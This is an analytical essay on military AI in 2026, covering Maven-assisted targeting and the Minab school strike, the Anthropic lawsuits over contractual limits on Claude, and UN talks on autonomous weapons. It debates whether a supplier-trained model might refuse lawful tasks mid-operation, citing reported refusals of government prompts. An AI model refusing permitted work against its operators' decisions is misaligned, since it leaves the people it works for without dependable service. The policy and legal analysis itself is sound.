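The United States has now used AI-supported targeting on a larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reported that Maven combined more than 150 data sources and that its language models included Anthropic's Claude.

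Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, told Manson that the tools do not "make targeting decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in a video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. No public evidence contradicts either statement, but neither shows how carefully people made the decisions.

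The worst known failure happened on the first day. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Bloomberg later reconstructed the error from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, as The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relates:

- The site had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By about 2017 walls separated the school from the compound, and satellite images from the next year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings.
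- In 2019 a US analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which went on listing it as military.
- Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag information that was outdated or contradictory. It did not flag this.

Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

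Holbrook's volunteers deferred to the robot by accepting its wrong answer. At Minab, the staff deferred in a different way: they seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody or something had checked. An operator trained to question the information on his screen may still not think to ask whether anything is missing.

Lack of time made this worse. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection had shrunk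 from 40 staff to nine during 2025.

The Pentagon's leadership chose to make these cuts, which ProPublica connects to Defense Secretary Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality". This does not show that anyone ordered or permitted an attack on a school, and in the accounts so far, the people who approved the target believed it was military. A UN-backed fact-finding mission nonetheless found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The UN Human Rights Council received the mission's findings, and the White House dismissed the Council as having achieved nothing for human rights.

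The Pentagon's investigation would settle some of this, but officials planned to withhold its findings until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of the public information comes from unnamed officials, who may prefer to blame software, old data or one another.

A built-in ban on attacking schools would not have saved the children if it had relied on the same database. A tool that Palantir added to Maven after the strike might have saved them. It reviews the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify the target, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. If it works, using software to check people's work may be more effective than asking people to check the software's.

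It is unclear whether the Maven software has made US strikes safer or more dangerous overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that its early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm, but the military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted. The paper also describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander judged it a threat and called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

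### Cummings's case for certifying the machine

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who flew fighters for the US Navy, thinks campaigners overrate human control. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she uses two disasters to argue that human judgement under pressure has such a bad record that civilians may be safer with machines that have passed strict tests.

In 1994, two American F-15s were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a surveillance plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know that. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

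In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American plane bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb hit the assigned coordinates, but the CIA had supplied the wrong ones, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process did not catch the mistake.

Cummings concludes that the most meaningful human control comes before the attack, when people decide which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. She would then require rigorous tests to show that a weapon identifies targets and responds to surprises better than people would in similar circumstances. The Tomahawk missile, she says, already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. If a weapon could one day meet it for moving targets, she thinks militaries would be obliged to use it. She would also end American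 weapons makers' protection from liability.

She wrote that machines using computer vision failed her test at the time. Image software that could recognise a school bus on the road might not recognise one lying on its side, and objects on a battlefield are often in unusual positions. Judging by the 2024 figures for Maven, software still seemed to perform worse than trained analysts.

Her argument is a good answer to the claim that a person watching a weapon in flight will prevent most mistakes. A pilot dodging missiles has little attention left for civilians, and as the earlier formula shows, keeping a person in charge leads to more deaths once the machine is more accurate than the person.

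The Minab strike is a harder case for her because the mistake came at the stage where she wants human judgement to be strongest. By her standard, the Tomahawk missiles were fit for hitting a building that had stood there for years. The mistake closely resembles the embassy bombing, which happened without any modern AI, so an error of this kind can occur without Maven. Certification would have to cover the databases and targeting support systems as well as the weapons. A tester could, for example, add a hundred sites that have changed from military to civilian use and count how many reach the final target list.

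Certification also would not have addressed the reported limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths. A machine that made no errors in identifying the militant or predicting his neighbours' deaths would have passed the test and carried out the strike.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

A commentary from the British defence institute RUSI recommends that people judge targets at a stage when they aren't rushed. This would work for fixed targets such as the Minab site, which planners could have examined weeks earlier. It wouldn't be possible for incoming missiles, and it would only partly help with people on the move, because a family may arrive after the review.

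A thorough review is also feasible. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that in an Army demonstration Maven let 20 people do targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. A military that saves that much labour can assign 63 people to look at recent photographs. If reviewers still lack time, it is because its commanders chose not to assign enough people.

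Deference is harder to prevent. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. But their own volunteers had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still gave way. A stronger safeguard would be to have one analyst assess the target without ever seeing the recommendation, and to refer any disagreement to someone else. Operators should also know how often the software has been right about the kind of target in front of them, since a general warning that it can make mistakes doesn't help them decide when to resist. Patricia Brennan, a serving US Air Force officer writing for the Washington Institute, likewise wants analysts who know when to question the machine.

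Supervisors could also plant false targets in the queue, much as airports show security staff fake weapons on their X-ray screens. This would keep analysts alert and measure how many errors they catch. Supervisors would need a reliable way to remove the false targets before anyone attacked them.

More time and better training do not help when the orders are permissive. The Russian drone pilots in Kherson apparently had a clear view and no machine to defer to, and civilians still died. In such cases the remedy has to constrain the people who set the limits, by lowering the ceiling on civilian deaths, letting lawyers object to it, publishing it after the war, and prosecuting where it was plainly excessive. An analyst can still refuse, but relying on that means expecting the most junior person in the process to correct the most senior.

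Militaries could test fairly cheaply which failure matters most in their own forces. They could give serving analysts a set of real past targets with some disguised schools and clinics among them, and randomly vary how much time each analyst has and whether they can see the software's recommendation.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Analysts catch many more of the errors with half an hour than with one minute | Time is the main problem |
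| Extra time helps only when the recommendation is hidden | Deference is the main problem |
| The software alone makes fewer errors than analysts using it | Cummings is right about this kind of target |
| Analysts recognise the civilians but approve the strike because the limit allows it | The orders are the main problem |

An exercise cannot show what commanders permit in a real war, so testing the last possibility also requires wartime records. In Gaza, the number of civilian deaths permitted in a strike on a junior militant reportedly rose from zero to 15 or 20. Figures for these strikes before and after the change would allow an unusually clear test if Israel released them. Investigators could compare the deaths per strike with the limit in force, how often officers rejected a name, and how long they took.

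## The US court fight over who sets the limits on military AI

Anthropic wrote limits on use into its contract to supply its Claude models to the US military. In 2026 the Department of War barred the company from its supply chain because Anthropic had refused to drop two of those limits. Claude is a general-purpose language model, not a weapon, but the lawsuits that followed are the closest test yet of whether a supplier may keep limits that the people controlling the AI reject. Two federal courts have ruled, one in favor of each side.

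### Two limits and a deadline

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on looser terms than the public gets. Those terms allowed it to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

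The department saw no security risk in those limits at the time, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The department's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

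That autumn, officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", the clause that Hegseth made policy in January for every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the limits. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence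 requires.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. In early March he made the designation formal under two procurement laws.

The government gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. US forces attacked Iran the day after Trump's announcement, when Claude was still running inside Maven.

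### A limit that the supplier could not enforce

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits. Lin found that they were purely contractual and that Anthropic couldn't see directly how the department used its models. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read these scores, and the scoring cannot change what the model does. If an officer had connected Claude to an armed drone in a secret programme, Anthropic would probably never have found out.

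So the limits, unlike a built-in constraint, depended on the department keeping its word.

The appeal court focused more on what Anthropic might build into the models later. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological weapons and trains it to follow the company's constitution. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, concluded that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The department could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude would fail to engage.

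The two findings are compatible because Anthropic could not change a model that the department had already installed, but it could train the next one differently.

### The department's best argument

An officer who plans an operation around software needs to know that it will work. If it refuses a lawful task halfway through, people may die, even if the supplier's motives were good. A government lawyer, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, said the worry was that Anthropic would go beyond "merely raising concerns" and alter the software.

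The department also has trouble checking for this. Huamani (2026) reported that its lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Testers can confirm that a model performs known tasks, but they cannot confirm that it will perform a task they haven't tested.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that stays inside a critical system while reserving control over its lawful uses. He filed the only brief from outside the government supporting the department in the appeal.

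The incidents behind the argument support it only weakly. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, but the agency was using the public version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The other incident was a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The majority said the dispute left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

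Claude does not seem to have failed troops in the field in either case. The department does not strictly need an example of such a failure, though, because a buyer who disagrees with a supplier about what a product is for has a good reason not to depend on that product.

The opacity argument is harder to defend, because it applies to every company's models. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining ground was distrust of Anthropic. That distrust was not irrational, since Anthropic had openly refused a term the department wanted. But a supplier that kept the same reservations to itself would be more dangerous, and it would have passed the department's test.

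### Anthropic's best argument

Most people would accept that a company may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong. A lorry maker can refuse to certify its lorry for carrying explosives, and the army can buy a different one. Anthropic asked for little more than this. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and nobody in the California case disputed that the department may choose its own supplier.

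A good reply to the worry about unreliable tools is that the department can stop buying Claude if it cannot rely on it. Lawfare published an argument that the government needs no extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor.

The department has a partial answer, which is that contractors also build Claude into systems they sell to the military, so the department could cancel its own contract and still have the model in another company's targeting software. That justifies telling contractors not to use Claude in military work, but not the wider ban Hegseth announced in February, which would also stop a company that makes tank parts from using Claude in its accounts department.

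Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei wrote that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. In his public statement, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

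The company argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model would not collect more than intended, but it would make the first problem worse.

The objection to autonomous weapons was therefore mostly about the machine, not the people who would command it. An officer who fully respected the law of war could still kill a family if he relied on a model that misidentified them as fighters.

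Anthropic's concerns were about governments as well as software reliability. In an essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on both subjects to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The emails may understate how much distrust of the government mattered, because a company is unlikely to tell a customer it wants to keep that it does not trust them.

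The two grounds call for different remedies. A test can settle a dispute about reliability. The department and Anthropic could have agreed on an error rate, perhaps that of trained soldiers doing the same task, and dropped the limit once Claude met that rate. The department could also reply that its own review under Directive 3000.09 should keep unreliable weapons from being fielded, but it sets the standard for passing that review and can waive it.

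No test of Claude would settle a dispute about the values of the people who control the weapons. If Anthropic feared that a future president would use autonomous weapons against the public, a more accurate model would only increase the danger.

### Why the courts reached different results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two procurement laws go to different courts. The laws also define a supply chain risk differently.

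| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: the court declines to suspend the designation |
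| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin rules for Anthropic | 25 September: the court rules for the department, 2–1 |
| Does the definition cover Anthropic? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |

Congress passed the first law in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into military networks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises Lin's reading that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith is not an adversary engaged in sabotage or subversion.

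The second law applies to anyone who might sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt how it works, among other things. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words give "manipulate" a sinister meaning. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. He accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but held that the law covers a supplier's actions regardless of motive. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, published by myMotherLode.

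Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not apply to Anthropic. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has this backwards.) In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. She warned that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

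The majority's reading fits the words of the law fairly well. People also extract data for innocent reasons, so the law doesn't list only crimes. But the reading has almost no limit, because every software company decides what its product will and won't do, and so manipulates it in this sense. The law does require the secretary to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Not renewing the contract, and adding a contract term that tells contractors to keep Claude out of military work, looks like such a measure.

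Under the ruling, a supplier's built-in constraints would seem to last only as long as the department wants them. Suppose a contractor delivered a drone with Arkin's governor locked into its software. Because the governor is designed to deny a function, the majority's definition would seem to cover it, and a secretary who disliked it could try to exclude the contractor. He would have no reason to object to a governor he had ordered himself.

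### Was it punishment?

The different definitions do not explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, because the First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions, whichever procurement law it uses.

Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them. She relied on what they did at the time, which was not how people who really feared sabotage would have behaved. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security. After the designation, the department kept negotiating and told the company "we are very close here". By the summer the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model.

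The appeals court majority found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for campaigning for AI regulation.

Lin's evidence is strong against the claim that officials feared sabotage, but weaker against the majority's explanation. A department that badly wanted Claude without limits might threaten to compel the company one day and exclude it the next, then keep talking in the hope that it would give in. This would be hard bargaining over a contract term, and the company's refusal of that term is not the same as expressing an opinion.

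The majority's explanation does not account for the scale of the response. A disagreement about a contract term explains why the department would end the contract, but not why Trump gave an order to agencies with no part in the dispute or called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Lin was also reviewing those wider measures, while the appeal court was reviewing only the narrower exclusion. Both courts could therefore be partly right, although that is harder to argue when the same secretary made both designations in the same week.

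The courts also differed on procedure. Lin held that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting, and the government admitted procedural errors under the first law. The second law lets the secretary act first if an urgent national security interest requires it, and the majority was satisfied that Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards. The urgency is hard to reconcile with the department's continued use of Claude in a war, but the military may see its inability to quickly remove a supplier it distrusts as evidence for its position.

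For now, the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The appeal ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeal court to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches practically every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed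 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the evening of 27 February, hours after Trump's order. It said that it shared Anthropic's two concerns, and published some of the contract's wording. The terms differ in ways that matter:

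| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms, as published |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Many military uses allowed, with named exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, in wording added days later after criticism |
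| Technical means | No access to Claude Gov after deployment | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software, and its cleared staff stay involved |

Anthropic's weapons limit applied regardless of what the law allowed, but OpenAI's restates limits that already bind the department. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so a weapon that had passed its senior review could apparently satisfy OpenAI's clause. The contract cites the directive by its January 2023 date, and OpenAI says later changes to the rules will not loosen the agreement. This could matter because Trump has ordered an update, but it is uncertain whether a court would read the contract as OpenAI does.

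OpenAI's other protection is a practical one, keeping the model in the cloud. This rules out some autonomous weapons, because a drone that must work when an enemy jams its radio cannot depend on a model in a distant data centre. It doesn't rule out a system that chooses targets in the data centre and sends them to the drone.

On paper, OpenAI kept more technical control over its deployed models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If the department had mainly worried about a supplier controlling models after deployment, OpenAI's arrangement should have troubled it more. The difference is presumably that OpenAI let the department decide which lawful uses to pursue. That supports the majority's view that the dispute was about a contract term, and weakens the claim that it was about security.

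Other companies also accepted broad terms. Axios reported in February that xAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses on classified systems. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a similar agreement. It reportedly included a statement that the AI was not meant for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no veto over lawful operations and required the company to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. A built-in constraint does little to limit the customer if the supplier must loosen it on request.

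Some OpenAI and Google employees took a different view and, in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief in its support.

One supplier's refusal does little to restrain a military that can buy a similar model elsewhere. It can delay a programme, and in this case it also led to a public argument about autonomous weapons that might otherwise have stayed private. A limit that every leading supplier insisted on would restrain the military much more, but it would also strengthen the objection that nobody elected the suppliers.

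### What the courts have not decided

The judges in both courts assumed that some military uses of Claude would be lawful, and argued about what the department could do to a company that declined to support them. Neither court ruled on whether autonomous weapons are lawful or whether the United States should build them.

The judges also did not decide whether Anthropic was right about reliability. Lin recorded the company's belief that Claude was not ready for lethal autonomous warfare, and the majority treated its refusal as a fact about the supplier. No judge heard evidence comparing Claude's mistakes with a soldier's, and they had no reason to ask for it in a procurement case.

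No court has considered Hegseth's other threat either, which was to use the Defense Production Act to demand Claude without its limits. If the government did that, judges would have to decide whether it can force a company to supply a model for a use the company rejects, and perhaps whether it can make the company's engineers train the model to stop refusing. Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead, so the company lost a customer but kept control of how it trains Claude.

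## What international rules would demand of those who direct the weapons

A treaty could bind the ministers and generals of every country that joined it, including those who choose their own weapons' settings, whereas a supplier's contract binds one customer and a court ruling binds one country. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The main proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user cannot predict, and regulate the rest.

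### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes barring states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". States also could not use autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit, such as those that keep learning after their release. Any other autonomous weapon could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

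That last rule leaves out objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. If a commander sends a weapon after the bus, but the bus has returned to its usual route by the time the weapon finds it, the weapon kills ordinary passengers. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in the meantime.

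The ICRC's ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be new, because existing law lets soldiers kill enemy fighters. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. A dishonest controller would also find the ban harder to get round than Arkin's governor. A commander who wants to attack villagers can defeat the governor by entering them as combatants, but this would not help under the ban, which covers combatants too.

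However, the rule would also ban the weapon that Arkin hopes to build, one that kills fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Nobody has shown that such a weapon exists, so the ban may do little harm today. It would do more harm if the technology improved, and treaties are hard to amend.

### Why some states want no new law

The United States, Russia and Israel say that existing law is enough. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said he saw no "convincing arguments" for new prohibitions and thought that autonomous weapons had big advantages for complying with the law of war. He accepted that humans must control the weapons, but wanted each state to decide how.

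The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a commander who releases a machine that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer is already breaking it. A treaty that only repeated this rule would add little.

The existing rules require an attacker to take feasible precautions, but they don't specify whether a drone may search for targets on its own for ten minutes or ten days. A commander who dislikes the rules can choose ten days and find a lawyer to argue that the choice is legal.

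### What the expert group agreed

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted a set of "elements" for a possible instrument by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The elements are not binding. The group's earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), spells out in some detail what states should require of commanders and operators:

| Subject | What the December 2025 draft asked states to ensure |
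|---|---|
| Judgement | A human assesses the legal obligations, within "a responsible chain of command and control" |
| Limits | Those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" |
| Settings | The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention |
| Intervention | People can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", or it disables or destroys itself |
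| Training | Commanders and operators understand what the weapon can and cannot do |
| Accountability | States investigate possible violations and hold individuals to account, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" |

The requirement in the row on intervention is weaker than it looks, because a weapon that destroys itself after an hour would satisfy it even if nobody could stop the weapon during that hour.

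States weakened the draft before they adopted it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, and the final text no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply.

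Losing the design and traceability requirements matters most when controllers reject the rules. Such controllers can loosen a constraint before an operator sees the weapon, and without traceable records, others may never learn who did it.

The phrase "human judgement and control" in the December draft also became "control and human judgment" in the later text, so "human" no longer clearly describes the control. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, shows that Israel preferred the new order because the old one suggested that a person must control the weapon continuously. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the control a weapon may need. Portugal's delegate had said that morning that control is inherently human.

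The chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript of the last day. This made the text harder to evade in one respect, because a sentry gun with an automatic mode would seem to count even if its owner promised to keep a person at the trigger.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control. It also understood each "must" as a reminder of a state's existing obligations. If other governments read the text the same way, it places no new legal duties on their commanders.

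### The Review Conference

The elements went to the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. A month earlier, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, had voted 163 to 5 for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was one of nine countries that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 votes for the previous year's resolution.

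A vote of that size does not decide anything in Geneva, because the CCW's 128 members work by consensus and any one of them can block a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day to keep observers such as the European Union out of the debate.

The main proposals differed in how firm a commitment they asked for:

- Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to start negotiations on rules for machines that kill without human control or accountability.
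- The chair of the conference proposed two years to negotiate a legally binding protocol.
- The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, as The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* reported.

Reports differ on whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. A campaigner told Reuters that both countries and Britain wanted to leave open whether the instrument would be binding. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the American broadcaster NPR, counts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

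Negotiators argued for hours over a few words before the conference ended, after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, Infocom reported. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Some delegations had objected to "negotiate", the conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to A News.

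Campaigners, who had asked for a binding protocol within one year, called this a watered-down mandate. It is still firmer than the result of the previous Review Conference in 2021, which Human Rights Watch reported gave the group ten days in the following year to "consider proposals". But the consensus rule has not changed, so the United States or Russia can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

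### What "meaningful human control" can require

Campaigners have used the phrase "meaningful human control" since about 2013. The British group Article 36 introduced it to describe what is missing when a person merely presses a button in response to a machine's prompt. Governments that agree on the general idea disagree about what the person has to do:

| Version | What people must do |
|---|---|
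| United States, in Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Israel | Exercise judgement, which they may do through design, settings, planning or activation |
| ICRC | Control the weapon's effects in each attack, though not necessarily the weapon itself |
| Bangladesh | Make a judgement about the particular attack that is more than "remote or procedural" |
| A proposal that Singapore opposed | Remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system" |

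Singapore objected that the strictest version of the rule contradicts the idea of autonomy. Its delegate gave the example of a weapon that defends against incoming missiles, where a person has only seconds and could not usefully intervene. This is a good reason to make an exception for missile defence, but not to relax the rule for a drone that searches a town for an hour.

A commander who despises the law of war could meet any of these standards. He could study the weapon carefully, choose its targets himself, limit it to one village for twenty minutes, watch the video, ready to stop the attack, and let it kill everyone there. He would be breaking the law on attacking civilians but not the rule on human control. The Russian drone pilots in Kherson had more control over their weapons than any of the proposals would require.

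The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven come closer to asking about values in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- The weapon must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If a crowd of children is a reason not to fire, then the appearance of children must change what the weapon does.
- At least one person who designs or uses the weapon must be in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that other people may justifiably hold him responsible for it.

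The commander in the village fails the first condition, because his weapon fires despite the best possible reason not to. He may pass the second, because he can understand others' moral objections without accepting them, and go ahead knowing they will condemn him.

A treaty could adopt the first condition as a test of how weapons behave. It could hardly require officers to hold particular beliefs, since no government would let foreigners examine what its generals believe. The December draft called only for "due regard for ethical considerations", which a commander could satisfy by thinking about ethics and rejecting it, and states removed that wording.

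Human control is still useful against such a commander because, if one named officer chose the village, a prosecutor knows whom to charge. Panama told the expert group that human control is necessary to decide who is legally responsible for a violation caused by a weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

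### Checking software

Inspectors can count missiles and measure their silos, but they would have more trouble with autonomous weapons, since a drone that needs a pilot's approval and one that doesn't may look identical. A government could show inspectors the first kind and install different software the same day. Reading the code would help only if the inspectors knew that the same code would run in battle. States also guard their code closely, and Türkiye said in September that nothing in the adopted text required states to share source code or training data.

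In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking records of attacks instead, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The weapon system records each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered.
2. The state keeps the recording secret but computes a hash from it, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the recording.
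3. It gives the hash to an international body, which notes the time.
4. If someone later questions the attack, the state shows the recording to inspectors, who compute the hash again and compare the two.

Inspectors would not need to see most of the recordings. Suppose that no person approved 5% of a state's attacks, and that the recordings would reveal this. Inspectors who picked *n* attacks at random would catch at least one with this probability:

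chance of detection = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

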